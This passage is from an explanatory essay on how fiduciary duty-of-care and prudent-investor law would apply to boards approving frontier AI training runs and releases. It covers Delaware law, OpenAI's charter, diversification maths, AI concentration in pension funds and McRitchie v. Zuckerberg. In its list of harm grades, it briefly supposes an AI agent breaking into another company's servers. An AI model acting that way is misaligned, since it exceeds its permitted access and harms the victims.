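# Prudence standards for fiduciary decisions with catastrophic and irreversible stakes

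## The duty of care and who would owe it for frontier AI

The duty of care is a legal rule about how carefully people must decide when they manage something for others. It binds trustees, company directors, doctors and lawyers, and judges have worked out much of its content in disputes over money, such as those over a trust fund that lost value or a company sold for too little. The developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, face a different sort of decision. Before a large training run or a release, someone with the power to refuse, usually a board of directors, must decide whether it goes ahead. Brian Israel, then general counsel of the developer Anthropic, told TIME in 2024 that time on the market with the best model is worth money, but more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe.

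If a board sells a company too cheaply, the shareholders can sue and a court can order somebody to pay the difference. An error over a frontier model might leave nobody alive to pay or receive damages. Anthropic has warned that AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This section uses "steward" to mean whoever holds the power to decide and, by law or by their own account, holds it for others, such as a board, a controlling foundation or a trust.

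### Care, loyalty and two kinds of standard

Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, define a fiduciary as a trusted agent with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward a principal. They give two justifications for the duty. The more common one is that the principal is vulnerable, because a patient or client gives power to someone who knows more and can be harmed as a result. The other, from scholars of law and economics, is that a contract cannot specify in advance everything a trustee or director should do, so the law imposes a broad duty and lets a court review the fiduciary's conduct afterward.

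*The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law* (Eisenberg, 2004) distinguishes the duty of loyalty from the duty of care by whether the director has a personal interest in the decision. A director who votes for the company to buy his own land raises a question of loyalty, while one who has no personal interest in the purchase but votes without reading the papers raises a question of care.

Eisenberg also separates the standard of conduct, which is how a fiduciary ought to act, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies to decide whether to impose liability. For a driver the two are the same, because he ought to drive carefully and the court asks whether he did. In American corporate law they differ. Directors ought to reach reasonable decisions by a reasonable process, but a court reviewing the substance of a decision usually applies a much weaker test under the business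 judgment rule, the presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest.

Eisenberg justifies this leniency by arguing that able people would refuse to serve if their possible liability far exceeded their pay, that a strict test could impose liability unfairly, and that directors afraid of lawsuits would choose safe projects over better ones. He illustrates the last point with a company that owns $100 million in assets and must put $1 million into one of two projects. Project X has a 75% chance of gaining $2 million and otherwise loses the $1 million, so its expected value is 0.75 × $2 million − 0.25 × $1 million = $1.25 million. Project Y has a 90% chance of gaining $1 million and otherwise returns the investment, so its expected value is $900,000. Shareholders should prefer X, although it is riskier.

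The example works because the worst result costs the company 1% of what it owns. Suppose X also carried a one-in-a-million chance of destroying $350 billion of other people's property. The expected loss from that chance would be $350,000, which would cancel X's entire advantage over Y. But the company cannot lose more than its $100 million, so its own expected loss from that chance would be at most $100, and a board that looked only at the company's balance sheet would still pick X.

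*The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) disputes Eisenberg's picture of two separate standards, treating the divergence between them as only "ostensible". The dispute is partly about labels, and on either view a plaintiff must show more than ordinary carelessness to make a Delaware director pay damages.

### How strict the duty is

The faults below run roughly from the easiest to prove to the hardest.

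| Standard | Fault that breaches it | Who typically faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Less care than a reasonable person would take | Drivers, doctors |
| Trustee's prudence | Less care, skill or caution than a prudent person would use for the purposes of the trust | Trustees, unless the trust's terms change the standard |
| Gross negligence | Fault well beyond ordinary carelessness | Directors of Delaware companies |
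| Bad faith | Intent to harm, or conscious disregard of a known duty | Directors with an exculpation clause in the company's charter |

The first two rows are similar, but trusteeship adds an explicit demand for caution. Under the Maine Legislature's *Prudent administration* section, which enacts a provision of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee must use "reasonable care, skill and caution". The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislatures, once used similar language, holding directors to the care of an "ordinarily prudent person". The revision that Eisenberg describes dropped that phrase because, according to the official comment, it suggests caution in the face of risk, and taking risks is central to a director's job.

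Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are chartered, directors breach their duty of care only if they are grossly negligent. The threshold for liability is often higher in practice, because a company's charter may include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for such breaches. Open Casebook's *Duty of Good Faith* reproduces the part of the 2006 *Disney* decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court distinguished gross negligence from bad faith, which no exculpation clause can excuse. The court held that gross negligence, including a failure to learn the available material facts, is not bad faith without something more, but that conscious disregard of one's responsibilities is.

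Exculpation is awkward for a dangerous technology because a director who approves a release without asking for the safety tests may breach the duty of care and pay no damages, unless he knew he had a duty to ask. A director who reads an alarming test result and knowingly ignores a duty to act on it risks being personally liable for damages. Exculpation covers only damages, so a court can still forbid a transaction.

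### The stewards and their legal forms

The practical effect of a duty of care depends on what process the law requires, whether anyone reviews the merits of the decision, and who can enforce the duty. These questions apply to both decided cases and legal forms.

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duty of care to the corporation. They must inform themselves and act in good faith, and if they do, courts mostly don't review the merits of their decisions. Shareholders enforce the duty, but they normally have to sue on the company's behalf. Outsiders can sue if the company's product injures them, but the directors owe them no fiduciary duty. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's offer to buy Twitter in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a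 public square, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer so far above their advisers' valuation.

The public benefit corporation, a form used by Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, is meant to loosen that constraint. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Under subsection (b), however, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or any interest the company's conduct affects. They also satisfy their duties to the stockholders and the company if their balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Courts can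 therefore still review the merits, but only an extreme decision would fail. Under subsection (c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict over the balance. Without a conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith for the purposes of exculpation, unless the charter provides otherwise.

Few people can bring such a case. Section 367 of the same statute limits suits over the balance to stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports for Anthropic's planned listing, 2% would be $30 billion of stock. Listing would therefore lower the threshold to $2 million, which any sizable fund could hold, but the plaintiff would still have to be an investor. Israel told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue, and that the corporate form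 gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

OpenAI also has a charity above its operating company. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders chose a nonprofit as the best vehicle for their mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under the plan in the letter, the nonprofit would control the new public benefit corporation. Directors of a charity serve its purpose and have no shareholders, and the main enforcers are public officials, here the attorneys general of California and Delaware. This is the closest existing law comes to a duty toward everyone. In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that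 their offices would enforce it, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). The campaign group Not For Private Gain counts 20 requirements that the officials attached to the company's restructuring and can now enforce, along with overseeing how the nonprofit uses its control.

Trustees owe the standard of prudence in the table's second row, but the person who sets up a trust can change it. California's rule, in Public.Law's *Probate Code section 16040*, lets the trust document raise or lower the standard and protects a trustee who relies on the document in good faith. The name of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's board, is therefore little guide to how much care its members owe. Israel said the directors it elects owe fiduciary duties to the stockholders, as any other directors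 do.

### A duty to humanity

OpenAI has claimed a greater duty for itself than any of these forms would impose. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI's Charter, which states the principles by which it pursues its mission, still contained the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In the next sentence, OpenAI promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. Both sentences use the language of loyalty, and neither sets out how carefully anyone must decide. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), omits the fiduciary sentence but writes of a responsibility to minimize harm, including "catastrophic harm", and of erring on the side of caution under uncertainty and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in. This is closer to a standard of care, though Altman attaches no legal term to it.

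No court appears to have enforced a duty of this kind against an AI developer. The nearest attempt was Musk's suit against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, over its change from a nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had donated without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). The judge left the time limit for the jury to decide because the parties disputed when the alleged breach took place (Daily Journal). On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claim (Fortune, 2026). The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. A win for Musk would have affected the company's structure and profits, with up to $150 billion returning to the nonprofit, but it would have had little to do with how carefully anyone approved a training run.

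California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta is one of the two officials who oversee the mission of OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which is also a defendant. But the two claims listed in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* are unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither depends on a fiduciary relationship, and no court has ruled on them.

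With the right plaintiff, the Charter's sentence might be binding. It partly meets a test in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) for when the facts of a relationship make it fiduciary, even if it doesn't fit an established category such as trusteeship. One party must have discretion over interests central to another's welfare, the other must be unable to protect itself, and the first must have undertaken to act in the other's interest and invited reliance on that. Humanity is plainly exposed to a frontier developer's discretion, and a published promise looks like an undertaking. But Lange applies the test to a much smaller case, the relationship between a developer and an individual user of its assistant, because a fiduciary owes duties to specific beneficiaries. He leaves conflicts between users for later work.

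Conflicts among beneficiaries are the first problem for a duty of care owed to humanity. Somebody dying of a disease that an AI system might help to cure wants speed, while a healthy person with young children may prefer delay. Fiduciary law addresses such conflicts through the duty of impartiality. As Benthall and Shekman describe it, a trustee or director may weigh competing interests unequally as long as the weights are not based on self-interest or favoritism. That would allow a steward to serve billions of people at once, but the steward still would not know how much risk those people accept, and nobody has asked them. For now, a duty of care owed to humanity is mostly an analogy or a company's description of itself. It can still guide conduct, since a standard of conduct may exist even where no court will review compliance.

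### Harm that leaves nobody to judge it

Altman does not define catastrophic harm. For decisions about frontier AI, it can be taken to mean harm that strikes a large part of humanity at once, on a scale that no company, insurer or government could make good. Harm is irreversible if no later effort can restore what people lost. Harm can have one property without the other, since a worldwide financial crash may be catastrophic but temporary, and a single death is irreversible but not catastrophic. What remains after the error matters most for the duty of care, and it falls into three grades.

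1. Money can repair the harm. An AI agent breaks into another company's servers, and the victim rebuilds them and sends a bill. Damages put the victim back roughly where it was, and the prospect of paying them gives the next board a reason to take care.
2. Money cannot repair the harm, but institutions survive it. The attorneys general wrote their 2025 letter after the suicide of a young Californian who had had prolonged interactions with ChatGPT. No judgment restores a life. Courts and legislatures are still there to assign blame and change the rules.
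3. The harm removes the people who would judge it. Human extinction is the plain case. A permanent loss of power by courts and electorates would have much the same legal effect, since nobody could bring a case that counted.

Fiduciary law relies heavily on judging decisions after the fact, and at the third grade nobody is left to judge them. A board that fears only liability will therefore ignore the outcomes that would leave nobody to bring a suit. For some dangers, lesser accidents would plausibly come first and reach the courts in the ordinary way, as the conduct in California's complaint already has, but a board would be unwise to count on that for all of them.

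Otherwise, a court has to review the decision before it is carried out. Eisenberg notes that courts apply standards of review when considering injunctions as well as damages, so the law already has a way to stop a decision in advance. To get an injunction, a plaintiff would have to learn of a training run or release in time, have standing to object, and persuade a judge to examine the merits of a decision that corporate law usually leaves to the board.

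## Harvard College v. Amory and the limits of diversification

The American standard of prudence for trustees goes back to an 1830 dispute over $50,000. A rich man named McLean had left that sum in trust to support his widow, and after her death the capital was to go to Harvard College and Massachusetts General Hospital. In his will he told the trustees, his wife's brother and her cousin, to lend the money on ample security or to buy "safe and productive stock", which could be government debt, bank shares or other stock. In February 1824 they chose shares in manufacturing and insurance companies. Shares in one, the Merrimack Manufacturing Company, had risen 20% by December 1825, but the investment as a whole later lost value. The college and the hospital demanded that the surviving trustee, Francis Amory, make up the loss. They lost in the probate court and appealed to the Massachusetts Supreme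 Judicial Court.

In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory*, the plaintiffs argued that shares in trading companies put the principal at risk. An English chancellor had seemed to accept as safe only securities whose capital the government had promised to repay. Judge Putnam, who wrote the Massachusetts opinion, concluded that the alternatives were risky too: "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard." He reasoned that a bank's capital depends on merchants who may go bankrupt, and that land fluctuates in price and its title can fail. He added that government credit had been badly impaired at the end of the last war, and that a shareholder can at least sue a company, whereas "the government can only be supplicated".

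Putnam held that the law could require only that a trustee act faithfully and with sound discretion, observing "how men of prudence, discretion and intelligence manage their own affairs". He thought such people may speculate with some of their money, but a trustee should copy what they do with funds they mean to keep permanently, considering both the probable income and the probable safety of the capital. He would not have let the trustees gamble on lotteries, even if McLean had been lucky with them. He also would not have let them buy high-dividend shares in a company whose charter would expire around the time the widow was likely to die, because that would have left nothing for the college and the hospital.

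Amory could have fallen somewhat short of that standard and still paid nothing. Because the will relied so heavily on the trustees' judgment, Putnam would have held them liable only for "gross neglect and wilful mismanagement", and he found neither. He also ruled on the separate ground that a probate judge had approved the choice of shares in 1824 over the hospital's objections and nobody had appealed. The opinion therefore sets a stricter standard for conduct than for review, as Eisenberg describes in corporate law, and partly for the same reason, that prudent people would otherwise refuse to serve.

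### From lists of safe investments to whole portfolios

New York was stricter. Ashmore Law's *The Uniform Prudent Investor Act* recounts that in the state's *King* case, Judge Woodruff required that a trust fund "always be subject to future recall" for the beneficiary, which ruled out bank, insurance and private stocks. In 1889 the state legislature enacted the original "legal list" of investments that fiduciaries could make. A list is easy to follow and check, but it approves assets only by type. A trustee could comply by putting the whole fund into one approved bond, leaving the beneficiaries dependent on a single borrower.

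Begleiter writes in *Does the Prudent Investor Need the Uniform Prudent Investor Act* that the fundamentals of the prudent man rule changed little between 1830 and 1990. Heavy criticism in the late 1980s led to a new rule, now section 90 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of the law. The Uniform Law Commissioners, who draft model statutes for the states, followed with the Uniform Prudent Investor Act in 1994.

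The Texas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003) includes Section 2 of the Act, which requires a trustee to invest as a prudent investor would, in light of the trust's purposes, terms and other circumstances, with the same care, skill and caution that the Uniform Trust Code requires. A court must evaluate each asset as part of the whole portfolio and of an overall investment strategy. For example, shares in an airline or in an oil producer would each be risky for a small trust on their own, but expensive fuel hurts the airline and helps the producer, so a trustee who owns both may carry less risk than one who owns only one.

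Under Florida's statute, no investment is prudent or imprudent on its own, and courts must judge the fiduciary's conduct, not the portfolio's later performance. Like section 3 of the uniform Act, the statute requires a fiduciary to diversify unless he reasonably believes that the beneficiaries' interests and the trust's purposes call for something else. Trustees with special skills must also use them.

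The change made trust law more tolerant of risky assets. The Act's prefatory note, quoted in Stimmel Law's *prudent investor rule compliance california*, calls the trade-off between risk and return "the fiduciary's central consideration". A trustee may now invest in a start-up that will probably fail, if the stake is small enough and the possible gain large enough. Someone could defend a frontier release in the same way, by arguing that a bold project can be prudent if the expected return is adequate for the risk. But the law tolerates the risky investment only because the trust would still have its other holdings if the start-up failed.

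### How far diversification reduces risk

The basic effect of diversification can now be shown with a little algebra, but Putnam had already noticed it in insurance. He wrote that an insurer that covers a fair proportion of all the property at risk will generally earn a reasonable profit and keep its capital whole.

Suppose a trustee splits a fund equally among n companies. Each company's shares have volatility s, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly return. Each pair of companies has correlation r, which is 0 if knowing one return does nothing to help predict the other and 1 if the two move in lockstep. The fund's variance, the square of its volatility, is the sum of n variance terms and n(n − 1) covariance terms, all divided by n² because each holding makes up 1/n of the fund:

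variance = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

As the trustee adds companies, 1/n shrinks toward zero and the variance falls toward r·s², but never below it. With s = 30%, r = 0.2 and n = 100, the variance is 0.09 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.01872, so the volatility, its square root, is 13.7%. With an unlimited number of companies, it would be 13.4%. The table gives the fund's volatility for other cases.

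| Number of companies | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 15.9% | 24.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13.7% | 23.3% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 13.4% | 23.2% |

The bottom row shows the undiversifiable risk, which affects all holdings together. At r = 0.2, going from one company to ten removes most of the risk that a trustee can remove, and going from 100 to every company in existence removes almost nothing. If the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.6 during a crash, a fund with 100 holdings becomes much riskier without the trustee buying or selling anything.

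### AI in pension portfolios

The Pensions Regulator warned British pension trustees about this in a release on "hidden" concentration risks, dated 22 October 2026 on its *Media hub*. Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* reports that the guidance asked trustees to add up their direct and indirect exposure to AI across the whole portfolio, run scenarios of severe but plausible market stress, and check whether diversification would still work if correlations changed in a downturn. The regulator was in effect asking trustees to stop assuming that r in the formula is low.

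The exposure to AI extends well beyond technology shares. 赵's *如何回避AI*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies involved in AI infrastructure make up about 40% of the value of the S&P 500. It also cites Apollo Global Management's estimate that AI accounts for nearly half of the year's investment-grade bond issuance, and reports that almost every major infrastructure project involves data centers. A fund may therefore hold Alphabet's shares, Alphabet's bonds and part of a data center that depends on Alphabet's business, and its reports will list these as three asset classes. The regulator's guidance also covers links through energy, property and finance, according to Arab 48's *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026).

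Index funds that weight companies by market value make the problem worse because they become more concentrated as the largest companies' share prices rise, even if no one decides to take more risk. A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) lists a review of such funds among the steps the regulator expects. Eight companies make up about a quarter of the MSCI World share index, according to Portfolio's *Kimondta a felügyelet* (2026). In June, Nest, the largest British workplace pension scheme, had roughly 11% of its £68.4 billion in the shares and bonds of eleven chipmakers and data-center operators.

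It is harder to say how unusual this makes pension funds. The Los Angeles County employees' fund could only estimate its AI holdings at between 8% and 19% of its assets, 赵 reports, and investors have no common definition of what counts as an AI holding. The analysis firm Markov Processes International studied about 50 large pension funds and found that their average excess exposure to AI was close to zero. This eases the worry that trustees are making a special bet on AI. But if the market as a whole has become a bet on AI, a fund with no excess exposure would presumably fall along with it.

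Investors haven't agreed on a response. Lider's *Veliki mirovinski fondovi smanjuju izloženost američkim dionicama* reports that about a third of 430 institutions surveyed by the consultancy Marsh planned to cut their American shares within a year. In a Morningstar survey, 500 institutions ranked AI valuations and concentration among their top risks and then raised their American exposure, according to Knab's (2026) *Asset owners have named their biggest risk and bought more of it*. Pension schemes dismissed several British fund managers who had held less American technology stock and missed the boom, according to Dagens PS's *Fick sparken för att de undvek AI-hajpen*. The Nasdaq 100 index then lost 20% before rebounding in late November, Portfolio reports.

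Evidence on whether such a fall would spread is mixed as well. In July, the Bank of England warned that a sharp correction in AI shares could take as much as 2.2 percentage points off British GDP, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). AI shares fell that month, and the Bank later found no spillover to core markets. But in September it warned that lower expectations of AI could hurt government debt as well as shares, because growth forecasts now partly depend on AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. A trustee who sells technology shares to buy government bonds may therefore see the bonds fall too.

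All of this concerns asset prices and is not evidence about physical catastrophe. Arab 48 describes the regulator's scenarios as slower adoption than investors expected, tighter regulation, and more investment than demand justifies. In the first and third, AI is less successful commercially than investors hoped. The catastrophe that a steward of frontier AI has to consider could come from systems that work extremely well but are in the wrong hands or outside anyone's control, and share prices might be at a record high the day before. A crash in AI shares would hurt pensioners badly, but it belongs to the first grade of harm, which money can repair.

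The remedies also differ. A trustee who fears a crash can sell Nvidia or lend to a water company, but selling Nvidia won't protect a pension scheme's members from an engineered pandemic. Concentration in AI shares may even set members' financial interests against their safety, because halting a dangerous training run could disappoint investors and reduce the value of members' retirement savings. Some shareholders go further and claim that, as universal owners with a stake in the whole economy, they can demand that companies protect it, which was the issue in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*.

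### One cause that destroys everything

Volatility is a poor measure of catastrophic, irreversible risk because it puts a loss that people recover from on the same scale as a loss that ends everything.

If 100 firms each have a 1% chance of failing this year, and the failures are independent, one firm fails on average. There is a 37% chance that none fails and only about a 1-in-2,000 chance that more than five do. The chance that all 100 fail is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, which a trustee can ignore. If the risk comes instead from a single event that has a 1% chance of occurring and would destroy all 100 firms, the average number of failures is still one, and each firm is as risky as before. But an investor who owns all 100 now has a 1% chance of losing everything, the same as if he owned only one.

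The second example corresponds to r = 1 in the formula, where the variance stays at s² however many holdings are added. A frontier system that could kill most people would be such a common cause of loss. If it did, it would destroy the developer, its competitors and companies that have nothing to do with AI, along with their owners. Under the Act, a court must judge a holding by its place in the whole portfolio, all of which could be lost in this case.

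Repeating the decision increases the total risk. A developer decides many times whether to train or release a powerful model. If its board accepts a 1% risk of ruin each time, the chance of surviving 50 decisions is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, and the chance of surviving 100 is 36.6%. Each decision would look much like the last, and the board could point to an unbroken safety record until the failure. To keep the total risk over 50 decisions to 1%, the board would have to limit the risk of each to about 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000.

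That calculation assumes that the risks are independent across decisions, and they may not be. Suppose the only danger were an unknown fact about a training method that made either the first use fatal or every use safe. Fifty uses would then carry a total risk of 1%, the same as the first. Correlation therefore lowers the total risk of taking the same gamble many times, although it hurts an investor who spreads money over many companies. A steward can rely on this only to the extent that the decisions are alike. A run of safe releases is decent evidence about one more model of the same sort, but weaker evidence about a model with ten times the computing power and new abilities.

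### Which parts of the rule still apply

The modern rule is more tolerant of risky assets than earlier law because, in a diversified portfolio, the other holdings limit the damage when one fails. A steward whose decision could destroy everything can't rely on that reasoning, since no other holdings would survive. He can't comply with the duty to diversify either, because there is only one civilization. Having several companies build different models doesn't diversify the risk if any one of those models could cause the disaster, and adding developers might make the disaster more likely.

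The older requirements apply even when nothing can absorb a loss. Section 2 ties the acceptable risk to the purposes of the trust. A fund that an heir will use to start businesses can still serve its purpose after losses that would leave a widow's fund unable to pay for her food. If a steward's stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity, human extinction would defeat that purpose completely.

The principle of preserving capital also applies here, and Putnam's example of the expiring charter fits well. He objected to an investment that pays one beneficiary generously during her lifetime and leaves nothing for those who come after her. A technology that made people alive today much richer but created a serious chance that nobody follows them would resemble shares in that company, with later generations in the place of the college and the hospital. The comparison isn't exact because Harvard,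 unlike later generations, already existed and could have a lawyer represent it.

Woodruff's demand that the fund stay open to recall is outdated for investing, because it excluded ordinary shares, which trustees now routinely buy. It seems better suited to releasing AI models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from customers if it discovers a danger, but once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy. Keeping the model on the developer's servers still offers only partial protection, because withdrawing it does not undo harm that has already happened.

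The word "caution" in section 2 is harder to apply because the Act doesn't specify how much caution a given danger calls for. The official comment in the Maine Legislature's *LD 1618* compares a trustee with others in a similar position. That comparison works when thousands of trustees invest for widows and their habits are known. Only a few companies train frontier models, and all of them are under similar pressure to go ahead, so their common practice is weak evidence of what prudence requires.

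### Whether large gains can justify a small chance of ruin

A defender of risk-taking can reasonably reply that capital is always at risk, as Putnam admitted, and that people die every day of diseases that better technology might cure. If the gains from AI are large enough, they could justify a small chance of ruin. Whether they do depends a good deal on how the steward values outcomes.

Suppose a gamble destroys everything people have with probability p and otherwise multiplies it by m. A steward who maximizes expected value accepts whenever (1 − p)m is greater than 1. If p is 1%, any gain above about 1.01% is enough. If the gamble doubles everything at the same 1% risk, the steward would never stop accepting it. After 50 rounds, the expected value is 0.605 × 2⁵⁰, or roughly 680 trillion, times what people started with, but there is a 39.5% chance that nothing is left. By round 500, the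 chance that anything is left is below 1%, yet the expected value is still rising because a tiny chance of an immense fortune outweighs near-certain ruin in the average.

Most people don't value wealth that way. A second million dollars usually matters less to them than the first, and economists represent this with a concave utility function, in which each further unit adds less than the one before. Concavity often doesn't rule out gambling with extinction. If utility is the square root of what people have, the steward accepts a 1% chance of ruin for any gain above about 2%, which is hardly stricter than the expected-value test. If utility is the logarithm, ruin counts as minus infinity and no gain can compensate for it, even if the chance of ruin is one in a trillion. With the logarithm, the steward also can't rank the options when refusing the gamble carries some chance of ruin too, because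 every option then scores minus infinity.

A utility function with a ceiling, which assumes that life can only get so good, falls between these two. Set the utility of ruin at 0, the utility of the present at u and the ceiling at U. The steward should then refuse any gamble in which p, the probability of ruin, is at least 1 − u/U, however large the gain. That limit is 50% if the present is worth half as much as the best possible future, and 10% if it is worth nine-tenths as much. This argument alone rules out a 1% risk for every possible gain only if the steward thinks life today has at least 99% of the value it could ever have. The ordinary mathematical forms of risk aversion are therefore not enough to show that the gamble is wrong, and anyone who says they are has probably assumed a curve close to the logarithm.

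A better objection is that the choice is rarely between this gamble and nothing. Suppose a year of further testing would cut the chance of ruin from 1% to 0.5%. Waiting then has the higher expected value as long as the delay sacrifices less than about 0.5% of everything at stake. A year of benefits is a smaller share than that if the benefits would be spread evenly over more than 200 years. The argument depends on the harm being permanent, because a permanent loss includes the benefits of all later years. It requires no special aversion to risk, but it does require the testing to reduce the danger, which will not happen if nobody learns anything during the year. It also fails for a patient who will die within the year, who would lose the entire benefit by waiting.

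The other approach limits the chance of ruin directly. The steward first discards every option whose chance of ruin is above some threshold, then picks the best of the rest. This comes closest to how Putnam's prudent men treat their permanent funds, because they may accept a fall in value but do not stake the whole estate on a favorable bet. But the Act contains no threshold, so somebody would have to choose one. A threshold of zero would forbid everything, including refusal if that also leaves some danger in place. A threshold for each decision would let a board split one large risk into many small ones that all pass, so the limit has to apply to the total risk, with each training run or release using up part of it. At 0.02% per decision, the board would also need far finer estimates than anyone can draw from a handful of past releases, and it would have to count wide uncertainty against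 an option.

Whichever test the steward uses, the stake belongs to other people. A trustee can't simply apply his own taste for risk, as an investor may with his own savings. If he wants the beneficiaries to release him from an ordinary rule of trust law, then under the comment in the Maine Legislature's bill they must all be capable of consenting and "not misinformed". Young children and people not yet born could not give that consent to a frontier developer.

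## McRitchie v. Zuckerberg and the claimed duty to protect the whole economy

A pension fund can't diversify away a danger that would harm every company it owns, but it might persuade the company creating the danger to stop. According to universal-owner theory, the fund often has a financial reason to try. A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its returns depend on the whole economy. If one of its companies profits by harming the others, the fund's share of the losses may exceed its share of the profit.

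Suppose a fund owns 5% of every company in a country. One of them, a chemical manufacturer, can gain $10 billion by dumping its waste in a river, which would cost the other companies $30 billion. The fund would gain $0.5 billion on its shares in the manufacturer and lose $1.5 billion on the rest, for a net loss of $1 billion. A founder who owns 20% of the manufacturer and nothing else would gain $2 billion.

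The argument works only if the fund also owns enough of the companies that are harmed. If it held 5% of the manufacturer but only 1% of the companies downstream, it would gain $0.5 billion from the dumping and lose $0.3 billion, so it would have a financial reason to let the dumping go ahead. Real funds have uneven holdings like these. *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling 2024) cites a calculation by the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have over half the world's people but supply only 8% of the portfolio revenues of BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. Under this argument, harm to people who own no shares counts only if it lowers some company's profits.

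### The suit against Meta's directors

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to turn this theory about investors into a duty of directors. Delaware courts say that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. McRitchie argued that stockholders are investors, that prudent investors diversify, and that a diversified investor's returns follow the economy over time. He concluded that directors must run a company in whatever way is best for the economy as a whole. He proposed starting with companies as important as Meta if that was too large a change to make at once.

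McRitchie relied on press reports about leaked internal documents, including one in which Meta's staff had found that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. He claimed that the board considered such harms only when they threatened Meta itself, and he contrasted the $5 billion that the board said Meta had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent on share buybacks in 2021. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held shares worth about $67.6 billion. McRitchie argued that such holdings gave Meta's leaders a conflict of interest with their diversified shareholders, so they should have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

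Laster (2024) dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* on 30 April 2024. J. Travis Laster is a vice chancellor, or judge, of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears the state's corporate disputes. He assumed the factual allegations were true, so he had to decide whose interests directors must serve. He concluded that directors must serve their own company's stockholders, in their capacity as stockholders of that company. He thought this point so basic that no Delaware court had needed to state it.

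His main reason was that shareholders entrust capital to a particular firm, and the directors' task is to make that capital grow. He traced this idea to cases such as one from 1832, in which New York's chancellor held that directors could be liable for speculating in stocks with money that shareholders had put into a coal-mining company. Delaware's rules on conflicts of interest also assume a single firm. A director with a financial interest on the other side of a merger usually has a conflict, whereas under McRitchie's theory owning shares in both companies could be a reason to trust the director.

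Laster also doubted that the change would help the public. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that competing companies could make their common shareholders' portfolios more valuable by producing less and charging more. A fund that owns several AI developers might benefit if they competed less fiercely. That could slow a dangerous race, but a price-fixing arrangement that did nothing for safety would serve the fund just as well.

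If McRitchie had been right about the duty, Meta's exculpation clause would not have protected the directors at this stage. Laster reasoned that directors who deliberately pursue the wrong objective may be acting in bad faith, which exculpation doesn't cover. The choice of beneficiary therefore affects directors' exposure to liability as well as the objective they should pursue.

### Externalities and the company's charter

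An externality is an effect on other people that a business leaves out of its own costs and revenues. Laster accepted that harmful externalities are a serious concern, but he thought state corporate law was "the wrong tool for the job". Companies that disliked a strict Delaware rule could incorporate in another state. He preferred regulation, which corporate law supports by treating a director who knowingly breaks the law for profit as disloyal to the company, even if the profit is larger than the fine.

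That support depends on how strong the regulation is. If a statute forbids a developer to release a model without certain tests, its directors can't treat the penalty as a business expense, but this rule doesn't restrain them from a dangerous training run that no statute covers. Laster drew on articles by Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who had urged reformers to seek stronger regulation. Laster acknowledged in a footnote that by 2021 Strine had more sympathy for reforming corporate law itself, partly because companies were using their power to weaken the political process that was supposed to restrain them.

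Laster described three ways in which a company could adopt McRitchie's rule through its charter:

1. A purpose clause could limit the company to businesses that benefit diversified investors and do not profit at the economy's expense. A shareholder could then ask a court to declare a forbidden activity void.
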